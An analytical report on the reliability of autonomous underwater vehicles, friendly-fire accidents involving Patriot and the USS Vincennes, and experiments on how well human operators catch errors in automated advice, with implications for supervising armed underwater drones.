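An operator that has never lost a vehicle cannot calculate a loss rate from past losses. *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010) describes a method that instead combines statistics with expert judgment. Operators log every fault and incident, and experts estimate how likely each one is to lead to the loss of the vehicle in open water, near a coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. Griffiths's *Results of Expert Judgments* reports a log of 67 faults for the later Autosub3 and a panel of ten independent and three internal experts.

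If a mission has several faults, the method combines their risks on the assumption that they are independent:

P(loss) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − Pₙ)

Two faults with risks of 10 and 20 per cent therefore give a combined risk of 28 per cent.

The last step estimates survival against distance travelled. It adapts the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to work out what share of patients survive for a given time. The ordinary version counts only deaths, so it would show perfect survival for a vehicle that always came home. The adapted version counts each fault as a fraction of a loss:

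S(r) = the product of (nᵢ − pᵢ)/nᵢ for all missions that ended before distance r

Here nᵢ is the number of missions that got at least as far as mission i, and pᵢ is the chance that the faults on mission i would have caused the loss of the vehicle. Suppose there were ten missions, and the shortest ended at 5 kilometres with a 20 per cent risk of loss. Estimated survival falls from 1 to (10 − 0.2)/10, or 0.98. The next mission ends at 8 kilometres without a fault, so the estimate stays the same. The third ends at 12 kilometres with a 40 per cent risk, so the estimate falls to 0.98 × (8 − 0.4)/8, or about 0.93. A fault with the same 40 per cent risk would have cut the estimate by a fifth on the second-longest mission and by two-fifths on the longest, so the curve is least certain at long distances.

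Autosub3's estimated chance of survival dropped steeply over the first 25 kilometres and then levelled off. This suggested running the vehicle for a while where people could still recover it, and sending it under the ice only if nothing went wrong.

### Two vehicles and 507 faults

*Reliability of Two REMUS-100 AUVs Based on Fault Log Analysis*, by Griffiths, Brito and colleagues, applied the method to two small vehicles that a Californian university had used for coastal research. The type was originally intended for finding mines. In 189 missions covering 4,031 kilometres, the university logged 507 faults or incidents, about one every 1.3 hours, but lost neither vehicle. It counted 173 of the missions as successful.

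Most faults were trivial. Seven of the 37 types accounted for 92 per cent of all faults. The most common, with 133 occurrences, was a vehicle failing to submerge on its first attempt.

A few incidents nearly ended in the loss of a vehicle. On one mission, a seal on an added sensor failed and the vehicle filled with water. It stayed up only because its propeller was turning fast enough, and it sank when it reached the pier, where the team retrieved it. On another, the positions of two navigation beacons were reversed, and the vehicle almost hit rocks before its operators rescued it. On a third, the vehicle ended up under a raft of kelp, out of contact for four hours. The team worked out its drift from the wind and current, then found it by its acoustic pinger.

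Four experts assessed the 37 types and disagreed widely. One put the chance of a failed first dive leading to loss at 0.5 per cent, and another put it at 0.001 per cent. The log cannot show which of them was right, because even at the higher figure there was about an even chance of seeing 133 failed dives without a loss.

Griffiths and colleagues therefore calculated separate results for optimists and pessimists. For a 14-kilometre coastal mission, the optimists put the risk of loss at 0.3 per cent and the pessimists at 1.9 per cent. For 25 kilometres under sea ice, the figures were 4.6 and 22 per cent, based on hardly any experience in ice. If every mission had carried the pessimists' coastal risk, the chance of completing all 189 without a loss would have been about 3 per cent, compared with 57 per cent at the optimists' risk. The optimists seem closer to the truth, although all four experts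 knew that both vehicles had survived. Griffiths and colleagues thought the gap was so wide that this way of combining judgments was "of limited value".

*On the Reliability of Experts’ Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk* (Brito and Chang, 2018) compared forecasts for a new under-ice vehicle, Nereid-UI, with the results of its first 16 missions. Five experts had assessed 113 possible failures from the design alone. For a five-hour mission, the optimists' estimates implied an 18 per cent chance of failure, and the pessimists' implied 45 per cent. Only the pessimists' forecast was statistically compatible with the results.

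This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because only seven of the 16 missions lasted five hours or more, and some were short tests of launch and recovery. The vehicle also kept sailing, so most of its failures cannot have been permanent losses. Still, the two results are reasonably consistent, since experts meet fewer unexpected problems with a mature commercial vehicle in coastal water than with a new design. A navy bringing a new type into service should probably plan on the pessimists' figures at first.

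### How a small risk adds up

If each mission carries an independent 1 per cent risk of loss, the chance of no loss in 100 missions is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one loss is therefore about 63 per cent. The table also gives the two estimates for the REMUS-100 on a 14-kilometre coastal mission.

| Risk per mission | At least one loss in 10 missions | In 100 missions | In 500 missions |
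|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (optimists) | 3% | 26% | 78% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1.9% (pessimists) | 17% | 85% | Over 99.9% |

Independence is a strong assumption for a fleet of identical vehicles, because they can share a defect. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the whole fleet has a hidden defect that raises the risk of loss to 10 per cent per mission, and that otherwise there is no risk. The average risk is still 1 per cent per mission, but the chance of at least one loss in 100 missions falls to about 10 per cent, from about 63 per cent if losses were independent. If the defect exists, the navy should expect to lose about ten vehicles over those missions. A few early missions without a loss would be only weak evidence that the fleet has no defect.

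The rate of loss is also hard to estimate from a single case. The American research vehicle ABE disappeared on its 222nd research dive, off Chile in 2010. On that record alone, its risk of loss per dive could have been from about 0.01 to 1.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Why a naval fleet may do better or worse

*Failure Modes and Reliability Analysis of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 150 studies and still names limited data as a central problem. It cites research that attributes more than half of all losses to power failures. The best-known losses had more varied causes. ABE probably imploded after a glass float failed, and Nereus, which vanished at about 9,900 metres in 2014, may have done the same. Autosub2 became trapped under Antarctic ice in 2005, possibly after a power interruption made it try to surface too early.

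A navy has some advantages over researchers. It can repeat similar missions with standard equipment. The Californian team, by contrast, had fitted nets, bottles and unusual sensors, one of which caused the flooding. Practice probably helps too. Chen and colleagues describe simulations of an Antarctic programme in which human errors became steadily rarer as the team gained experience.

Marine Technology News' *Australian Maritime College, HII Celebrate Near-Perfect REMUS 100 Reliability* (2026) reports that one vehicle completed 935 deployments in seven years with two days of downtime from material faults. More than 400 Australian navy operators trained with it. Because the same vehicle made every trip, the figures imply a risk of permanent loss below about 0.3 per cent per deployment, at 95 per cent confidence. But the college and the manufacturer chose which vehicle to publicise, and they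 would not have chosen one that was lost early. The downtime figure also excludes faults that crews can fix between dives.

Much of what saved the Californian vehicles would be missing in wartime. Their operators were close enough to step in, and an enemy could also use a pinger to find a lost vehicle. Enemy attacks and long missions far from help add to the risk. The Dive-LD that Iran captured in 2026 had malfunctioned more than a day earlier, according to the US military. Risk estimates from peacetime research therefore need adjusting before anyone applies them to a war. *A Bayesian Approach to Predicting Risk of AUV Loss* offers one method, which starts with the experts' estimates and updates them for the effects of a new environment on the vehicle and, separately, on its support ship. Military planners could add enemy action in the same way, but would have to estimate its effects largely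 by judgment.

*A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026) recreates failures from the field history of Odyssey II, an MIT vehicle, including one in which weight shifted inside the hull. Existing monitoring methods can detect that a vehicle is behaving abnormally, but they do not identify the cause or decide whether to continue the mission. The simulator tests whether a large language model can do both. Because the faults were simulated, the results do not yet show whether a vehicle would survive them at sea.

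### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Fault logs are less useful when the equipment mostly works and the danger comes from how people act on its output. Air defence has the best-documented accidents of this kind. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot system defended troops against ballistic missiles and could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

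On 22 March a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The equipment sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which found eight contributory factors. The battery's computer used criteria for anti-radiation missiles that covered many types available worldwide and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted IFF codes, but nobody had loaded these into the battery's equipment.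 The battery's communications suite was still in transit from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

Patriot crews also learned to react quickly and trust the system, but had little practice at recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

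The American account was narrower. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), U.S. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry agreed that a working transponder would have prevented the shooting. The British list is still more useful, because transponders sometimes fail and the list includes other things that could have protected the aircraft.

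On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq, killing the pilot. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a coordination centre, which also designated the jet's path as a missile track. A second check like this adds little protection unless the people doing it have their own information.

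The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. It found that encrypted IFF had worked very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that air-defence units shared too little information. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, whereas this war involved nine missile engagements amid about 41,000 friendly flights. Software that mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile would produce 41 false alarms against nine real ones. The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more oversight and control.

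In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley drew on more than 35 years of work with air-defence crews as a US Army psychologist. In a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, a defence news site, he warns that an automated system with a poorly trained crew becomes "a de facto fully automated system". The RAF inquiry described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained. Both judgments can be right if the crew had completed a course that taught the wrong skills.

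### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and linked it to a military code, and the captain believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was about to attack.

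The U.S. Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew's errors came largely from stress and their expectation of an attack.

A system can be poorly designed even if it works as intended. The large tactical screens on the *Vincennes* did not show altitude, so officers had to get it from smaller displays or from one another. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, uses the *Vincennes* and Patriot cases to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy equipment and develop software contribute to such disasters. It also covers the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. Early findings of human error therefore deserve some caution, because investigators can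 identify who took an action much sooner than they can work out why that person thought it was right.

### Drone boats in the 2025 tests

The U.S. Navy's drone boats have had less serious accidents. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one had stalled during a test off California that summer and another had hit its side, ridden up over its deck and fallen back into the water. In a separate test a few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea before rescuers pulled him out.

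A person with knowledge of the events told Reuters that both incidents involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. This anonymous account is much weaker evidence than a published inquiry, and it does not include how much each cause contributed. It does identify a risk for any navy that buys a vehicle from one company and its autonomy software from another. The two may fail in combination even if each has passed its own tests.

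### Machine, human and arrangement

These accidents involve three kinds of failure. A machine fails when it does not do what its designers specified, as happened with the Tornado's IFF. A person fails by misreading or ignoring good information. The arrangement between them fails when the machine and crew both do roughly what they were built or trained to do and the result is still wrong.

| Event | Machine | Human | Arrangement |
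|---|---|---|---|
| REMUS-100 near rocks | No fault reported | Beacon positions reversed | No check caught the mismatch in time |
| Tornado, 2003 | IFF failed without warning | Crew fired within their rules | Broad criteria, missing codes and links, training to trust the system |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Jet classified as a missile | Battery and centre both accepted the track | Little sharing of information between units |
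| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Navy found that Aegis worked as designed | Crew misreported altitude and code | Large screens did not show altitude |
| Drone boats, 2025 | Software failures reported | Error reported, details unclear | Poor communication between separate systems |

Whether an accident counts as a machine fault or a crew error is open to argument. Patriot's software applied its criteria correctly to the Tornado, so an engineer might call the machine sound, while the crew could reasonably say that it had shown them a missile that did not exist. The classification affects the remedy. Blaming the crew leads to retraining or punishment, but a new crew with the same criteria, instructions and missing codes might well have fired too.

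The missing reply is the part of the Tornado case most relevant to armed underwater drones. Patriot's software treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile. Almost nothing would reply to a submerged drone, because merchant ships identify themselves by radio, which it cannot receive at depth. A rule that treated a missing reply as suspicious would therefore flag nearly every ship.

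### What accidents can and cannot show

Accident files leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong. According to Breaking Defense, two of 11 Patriot launches (18 per cent) brought down friendly aircraft. Measured against 41,000 friendly flights, the rate was about one in 20,000. The launch figure is more relevant to how far a commander should trust a decision to fire, while the flight figure is closer to the risk for an individual pilot. Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

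Neither figure includes near misses, so we can't tell whether human supervision prevented many deaths or none. Patriot crews may have correctly held their fire against dozens of false alarms, or they may never have overruled the system. Navies could avoid this gap with underwater drones by logging every false classification and every refusal to attack, much as the Californian team logged harmless faults. Without such a log, accident investigations can still show how a failure happened, but not how often to expect one.

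Air defence also allows less time than much undersea work. The Patriot crew had about a minute, whereas a suspected mine or a submarine in port may stay put for hours. A drone's operators have less time when dealing with a moving ship or an approaching torpedo. The acoustic exchange worked out earlier, including a cropped sonar image sent on request, would take 40 seconds, not counting the time operators need to think.

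Extra time helps most when it brings new information. Seeing more of the Tornado's flight path would probably have changed its classification. The *Vincennes* crew watched Flight 655 for several minutes and already had its correct altitude aboard, but did not correct the error. An operator may learn no more from a sonar image in ten minutes than in ten seconds, so a rule requiring a second look from another angle would help more than a longer deadline.

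## Experiments with human operators

In experiments, researchers know the right answer in every trial and control how often the machine gets it wrong. They can therefore measure whether people would do better without the machine. They can also count how often people believe a wrong display or accept wrong advice, which is the usual result of automation bias, and how often they reject right advice. Psychologists call trust "calibrated" when people rely on a machine about as much as its accuracy justifies, which should reduce both kinds of mistake.

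### Choosing vehicles with an automated adviser

Shayne Loft of the University of Western Australia, Adella Bhaskara of Australia's defence science agency and their colleagues have built a series of experiments around one task. On each mission, the participant sees a map with a search area and two uncrewed vehicles, which may travel by land, by air or on the surface of the water. Which vehicle is better depends on how soon each would arrive, how easily it could be detected and how much fuel it would use. The weight of each factor varies by mission, and conditions along the route, such as rain, can change a vehicle's scores. A program called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B, and the participant chooses between them.

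The experiments vary the system's transparency, meaning how much it shows its operator about what it is doing, why, and how sure it is. With the basic display, participants see only how heavily the Recommender weighted each quality. The detailed display adds the Recommender's scores for both vehicles, the conditions included in its calculations and the estimated effect of each condition. If the Recommender left out a storm, the storm's symbol is missing from the graph, so an attentive participant can spot the error.

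In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore et al. (2024) gave this task to 131 students. Each completed 200 missions, half with each display, and had at most 25 seconds per mission. The Recommender was right 75 per cent of the time.

| Measure | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Overall accuracy, calculated from the two rows above | 82.5% | 86.5% |
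| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

(One of the paper's tables seems to print the two acceptance rates the wrong way round. The figures here follow its text and its more detailed table.)

The participants did clearly better than the machine, which would have scored 75 per cent alone. The detailed display made them faster and slightly less burdened, but it hardly changed how often they caught an error. With either display, they missed more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations.

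The paper's main measure of accuracy can hide this. Sensitivity, or d′, describes how well people tell right advice from wrong:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of right advice that people accept, F is the share of wrong advice that they accept, and z converts each share into a distance on the bell curve. Sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15 with the detailed display, almost entirely because people accepted more of the right advice. For a navy worried about attacking the wrong ship, the share of wrong advice that people accept matters more.

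It is less clear that the machine helped the students. In 20 practice missions without advice, they chose correctly 82 to 84 per cent of the time, about as often as they later did with the basic display. They were still learning during practice, so they might have done better alone by the end.

#### More reliable advice and higher stakes

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested whether people check a reliable machine less carefully. They assigned 193 participants to a Recommender that was reliable on either 65 or 90 per cent of missions and gave either a medium or a high level of detail. Participants had up to 60 seconds for each of 120 missions and also had to judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate.

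More detail cut the average time for a correct decision from 18 to 13.5 seconds and reduced workload from 57.6 to 53 on a 100-point scale. It also stopped people from rejecting too much of the less reliable machine's good advice. But participants given the most detail rejected 76 per cent of the less reliable machine's wrong advice and only 65 per cent of the more reliable machine's wrong advice. The researchers had planned this comparison, but their broader statistical test showed no clear effect of reliability on error-catching, so the result is suggestive.

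Even if people do relax, the better machine can still lead to fewer mistakes. If 35 per cent of the advice were wrong and people accepted 24 per cent of that, 8.4 decisions in 100 would follow bad advice. With 10 per cent wrong and 35 per cent of that accepted, the figure would be 3.5. (The Recommender's advice was wrong less often than this, because the researchers also counted it as unreliable when it made an error that did not change its choice of vehicle.)

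Higher stakes may make people more careful. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a program advised participants on missions, and a mistake cost more money on some missions than on others. Participants could pay to check the advice with a calculator. When more money was at risk, they checked more often, rejected more wrong advice and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency led them to check less and did not make their decisions more accurate. Participants may have thought a clear explanation made checking unnecessary, even though it came from the same program that had made the error.

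#### Comparison with Mercado and colleagues

In a similar earlier experiment by Mercado and colleagues, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), participants gave orders to a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles while a software agent offered a preferred plan and an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people used the agent's advice more accurately when it was more transparent, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload. Some displays also warned of uncertainty about the surroundings, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

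This result looks more favourable to transparency than the Australian results, but they mostly agree that transparency improves overall accuracy. The experiments differ in how well they can measure how often people catch errors. With eight missions at each level, each person saw only a few cases of wrong advice, whereas participants in the 2024 experiment saw 25 with each display. In an experiment that Bhaskara and colleagues published in 2021, more transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong and more likely to accept the wrong advice.

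*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) best summarises the Australian work, pooling six of the group's experiments. On average, participants using the more detailed display accepted right advice more often, made correct decisions faster and had a lower workload, but they did not reject wrong advice more often. They were also more inclined to agree with the machine in general. Pooling makes a chance result less likely, but all six experiments used the same task or a close variant, so any peculiarity of that task would affect them all.

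### When a supervisor lowers accuracy

A supervisor improves on a machine adviser's results only by correcting more errors than they introduce. Suppose the machine is right in 90 of every 100 cases, and the supervisor rejects 60 per cent of its wrong advice, correcting six of the ten errors. If the supervisor also rejects 5 per cent of the right advice, that spoils 4.5 good decisions, and the team is right in 91.5 per cent of cases. If the supervisor rejects 10 per cent of the right advice, that spoils nine, and the team is right in 87 per cent of cases, which is worse than the machine alone.

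When there are only two options, so that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer, the general formula is:

Team accuracy = r(1 − f) + (1 − r)c

If a machine adviser is right with probability r, and its supervisor rejects a share f of its right advice and a share c of its wrong advice, then supervision raises accuracy only if (1 − r)c is greater than rf. The more often the machine is right, the smaller the share of right advice the supervisor can reject before supervision lowers accuracy.

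| Adviser's accuracy | Errors corrected per 100 cases, if the supervisor catches 60% | Share of right advice the supervisor can reject before accuracy falls below the machine's |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15 | 20% |
| 90% | 6 | 6.7% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 0.6% |

In part of the 2024 experiment, the Recommender told 67 of the students whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in its advice. The researchers had told them that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent, which was accurate. When the Recommender was highly confident, the students accepted 91 per cent of its right advice and rejected 64 per cent of its wrong advice. They were therefore correct 88 per cent of the time, slightly below the 90 per cent they would have scored by always agreeing. With the detailed display, they roughly matched the Recommender. Their supervision was more useful when the Recommender was only somewhat confident,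 as they scored about 82 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the Recommender alone.

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a study of face matching, predicted the same pattern, in which people would do better with help from an algorithm that was right 95 per cent of the time, but still worse than the algorithm alone.

Overall accuracy counts every mistake equally, which is rarely appropriate for weapons. Suppose that each piece of advice in the example is a recommendation to attack, and that it is wrong when the target is a civilian ship. Over 1,000 recommendations, the supervisor who lowers accuracy to 87 per cent prevents 60 attacks on civilian ships and cancels 90 justified attacks. Although the machine alone is more accurate, the supervisor is worth having if one attack on a civilian ship is more than 1.5 times as bad as one missed opportunity. The team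 would still attack 40 civilian ships, so being better than the machine alone does not make the team acceptable.

### Sonar operators and automatic target recognition

Of these experiments, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) is the closest to underwater drones. The team, from Dalhousie University and Canada's defence research agency, asked 70 volunteers from the university to find mines in sonar images of the seabed. The researchers inserted an artificial mine into half the images, adjusting the shadows and noise to look realistic. In some blocks, target recognition software drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine.

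The software was right in 83 per cent of images on both of its settings, but one setting raised more alarms than the other. Navies usually prefer more alarms to more missed mines.

| | Fewer alarms | More alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mines missed, out of 50 | 11 | 5 |
| False alarms in 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Share of alarms that are real, if half the images contain a mine | 87% | 79% |
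| Share that are real, if one image in 100 contains a mine | 6% | 4% |

Without the software, the volunteers were right on 70 per cent of images in their first block and 84 per cent in a later one. With it, they were right on 81 per cent at the setting with fewer alarms and 82 per cent at the setting with more. The software alone was right on 83 per cent, so combining it with the volunteers did not improve on what either could achieve alone. The volunteers' sensitivity and their confidence in their own ability were both significantly lower at the high-alarm setting than in the later block without the software.

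Although the person and the software were each fairly accurate, combining them did not improve accuracy. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in fewer than 3 per cent of images, so a team that always resolved disagreements correctly could reach 97 per cent accuracy. But they would disagree in about 28 per cent of images, and the person would be right in only 52 per cent of those, so choosing between them without other information would be little better than chance. Another view of the object would help, as would a reliable sign of which of the two was less sure. A navy could also divide the images by type of seabed, with software handling the easy areas and analysts concentrating on the difficult ones.

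The table's last row suggests a problem that the experiment could not test. Real searches cover large areas with few mines, so nearly every alarm would be false even if the software's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. People who encounter many false alarms may start to ignore them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. An analyst who dismissed every alarm would be right about at least 94 per cent of them but would miss every mine.

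#### How reliable an aid has to be

Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed earlier experiments on imperfect diagnostic aids and estimated that once an aid's reliability falls below about 70 per cent, people tend to perform worse with it than without it. The figure is a reason not to field weak software on the assumption that an operator will correct it.

The sonar software scored well above 70 per cent but did not help the volunteers, because they became about as good as it was. A navy would do better to compare an aid with its own analysts on the same images than to rely on a 70 per cent threshold. An aid that scores 85 per cent might distract a trained analyst working on a familiar seabed, while a worse one might help a tired analyst facing thousands of images.

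### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. They varied how competent the adviser was said to be and measured how much participants knew about AI.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make operators more trusting without making them better at noticing errors. This is uncertain because the researchers did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, and those who had studied AI may have differed in other ways.

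The large sample makes it more likely that automation bias exists well beyond Australian and Canadian universities. But members of the public completing a survey experiment are no more like a submarine's crew than students are, and identifying an aircraft's markings is quite different from identifying a sonar shadow.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Most of the experiments above required one decision at a time. A real operator may be responsible for several vehicles, and the usual estimate of how many uses two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with it before it can continue alone. The maximum number of vehicles is:

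N = NT/IT + 1

If each vehicle works alone for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, an operator can handle six vehicles, helping the other five while the first works alone.

That answer assumes that the vehicles need help one at a time. If all six need it at once, the last waits 20 minutes for the operator. Even if the requests are independent and the times vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of 5.7 minutes with six vehicles and 1.5 minutes with three. A ship moving at 15 knots covers about 2.6 kilometres in 5.7 minutes. An operator who may have to approve an attack on a moving ship can therefore supervise far fewer vehicles than the formula gives.

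Requests from underwater drones are particularly likely to arrive together. Several vehicles in the same area may encounter the same convoy or the same unfamiliar type of rock. When a failed relay recovers, the messages that accumulated during the break can all arrive within minutes. The vehicles may also share one acoustic channel, so requests have to wait their turn to be sent before they reach the operator.

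The formula can also greatly overestimate how many drones one person can supervise if planners confuse neglect time with time out of contact. Neglect time lasts only as long as the drone keeps doing acceptable work, and a submerged drone may go off course or misclassify a ship long before anyone hears from it. If a drone needs ten minutes of planning and is then out of contact for ten hours, counting all ten hours as neglect time gives 61 drones per operator, who could not correct any of them during those hours.

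Laboratory tasks usually give the operator a better view than an operator of underwater drones would have. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, one participant worked with four simulated aerial drones to find a safe route for a convoy. The participant could watch live video from all four and photograph targets that the drones' software had missed. An acoustic modem could not carry even one of those streams, so the operator of four underwater drones would have far less chance of noticing something the drones had failed to report.

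When requests outnumber the people available, a navy could let the machines make more of the decisions. Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* that weapons decisions may need more automation when time is very short. Their study for the U.S. Navy analysed scenarios and did not test operators. The argument is weaker for a drone lying in wait for a ship than for defence against incoming missiles, because the drone can usually let its target pass.

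### What might help the supervisor

#### Confidence displays

Telling participants how confident the program was had no overall benefit in the 2024 experiment. They used the information, catching 74 per cent of errors when the program was somewhat confident and 64 per cent when it was highly confident. But they also rejected more good advice in the less confident cases, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Combining the confidence label with the detailed display did not help either.

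An earlier experiment with pilots, by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), had a better result. Tatasciore et al. think this was because accuracy differed much more between its confidence levels. The pilots' system gave advice about ice on the aircraft, which was right 89 per cent of the time when confidence was high but only 25 per cent when it was low. Some pilots did the opposite of the advice whenever confidence was low, which would usually have been correct. An underwater classifier's confidence ratings would be useful if they separated good advice from bad that sharply in the waters where the drone operates. If unfamiliar mud causes the software to give wrong answers with high confidence, the display would lead the operator to check least when an error was most likely.

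#### Letting operators choose the detail

In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether people pay more attention to an explanation they have asked for. They ran two experiments, with 73 and 88 students and a Recommender that was right 80 per cent of the time. Participants asked for the detailed display on only 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, although there was no penalty for doing so. In the second experiment, almost a quarter never asked for it. Having the choice did not improve accuracy compared with a fixed display.

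Participants in the first experiment chose more detail for missions they considered difficult, but not when more money was at stake. Higher stakes did not make them more accurate either. These findings on stakes conflict with the 2021 result, so the seriousness of an attack may not by itself make an operator check more carefully.

#### Practice and information about errors

In the sonar experiment, practice seems to have mattered more than the software. Accuracy without the aid rose by 14 percentage points within one session, although the volunteers received no feedback after the training block. Participants in the 2025 experiments also showed signs of learning. In the second experiment, the detailed display improved sensitivity among participants who used it in the last block, but not among those who used it in the first. Short trials with beginners may therefore underestimate how much a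 good display can help people who use it every day.

Knocton and colleagues also told half of their volunteers how often to expect false alarms. These volunteers trusted the software more, and their tendency to report a mine stayed about the same when the software's setting changed. The others became more inclined to report a mine when the software raised more alarms. The information did not make anyone better at telling mines from rocks, but it is still worth giving because this takes little effort and makes operators less influenced by an arbitrary software setting.

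Training could also include realistic machine errors. The Patriot crews described earlier had little practice at recognising false alarms, and operators will get little in ordinary use if the machine is usually right. Instructors could insert known errors into recorded missions, show trainees which ones they accepted, and discuss what evidence could have revealed them. The experiments described here did not test such a course, so its benefit is plausible but unproven.

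#### Active trust management

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes a framework for monitoring and influencing people's trust in a robot. Before the mission, team members answer questions about their trust in the robot, learn how it makes decisions and where it may fail, and agree when people will take control. During the mission, a system estimates trust from signs such as where people look or how closely human and robot movements match. It can then change the robot's behaviour, give an explanation or hand more control to a person. The goal is enough trust for the task, which sometimes means reducing trust in a robot that is poorly suited to it.

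Webb and Hunt outline a framework with some supporting experiments, but it still needs testing as a whole. With an underwater drone, the slow acoustic link would rule out most of the adjustments during the mission. The preparation beforehand and the review of recordings afterwards would transfer well.

Higher trust is a poor measure of success. In the 2024 experiment, the detailed display raised trust but barely changed how often people rejected wrong advice. Anyone managing trust should measure which advice people accept as well as how much they trust the machine.

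### From student volunteers to combat crews

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, which found that most took place in laboratories and had limited application to real settings. One practical reason for working in laboratories is that a reliable comparison needs dozens of people making the same decisions under controlled conditions, and few navies can spare that many qualified operators.

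The students in the Australian experiments averaged between 20 and 25 years old and usually worked for two to two and a half hours, for course credit or a modest payment. Crews have more training, better knowledge of their equipment and stronger reasons to avoid mistakes, so they may catch errors that students miss. For example, a sonar analyst who has seen thousands of rocks has information that a first-year undergraduate lacks. The team formula gives a better result when the supervisor can correct the machine without rejecting its good advice.

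Other differences probably make supervision harder in combat. Participants saw all the evidence they needed on one screen and, in the vehicle-choice experiments, learned after each mission whether they had been right. An officer supervising an underwater drone may see only a label or a small crop of an image, and may never find out what the object was. The Recommender was wrong on a fifth to a quarter of missions in the 2024 and 2025 experiments, so participants had frequent reminders to check it. A system good enough for naval service should fail much less often, and the comparison between reliable and unreliable advisers suggests that people would check it less.

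Stress, fatigue and competing tasks probably matter too. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, earlier experiments found that transparency did not remove the harm from time pressure or a second task. Real crews may face both, along with fear that no ethical experiment can fully reproduce and an expectation of attack, which contributed to the errors aboard the *Vincennes*.

The percentages from these experiments should therefore not go into a safety case for an armed drone. The general pattern is better supported. In several experiments, explanations helped people accept good advice more than they helped them catch bad advice, and accidents with trained crews show that professionals also follow wrong displays. Until a navy has measured how many of the machine's errors its operators miss, it can reasonably assume that they will miss some.

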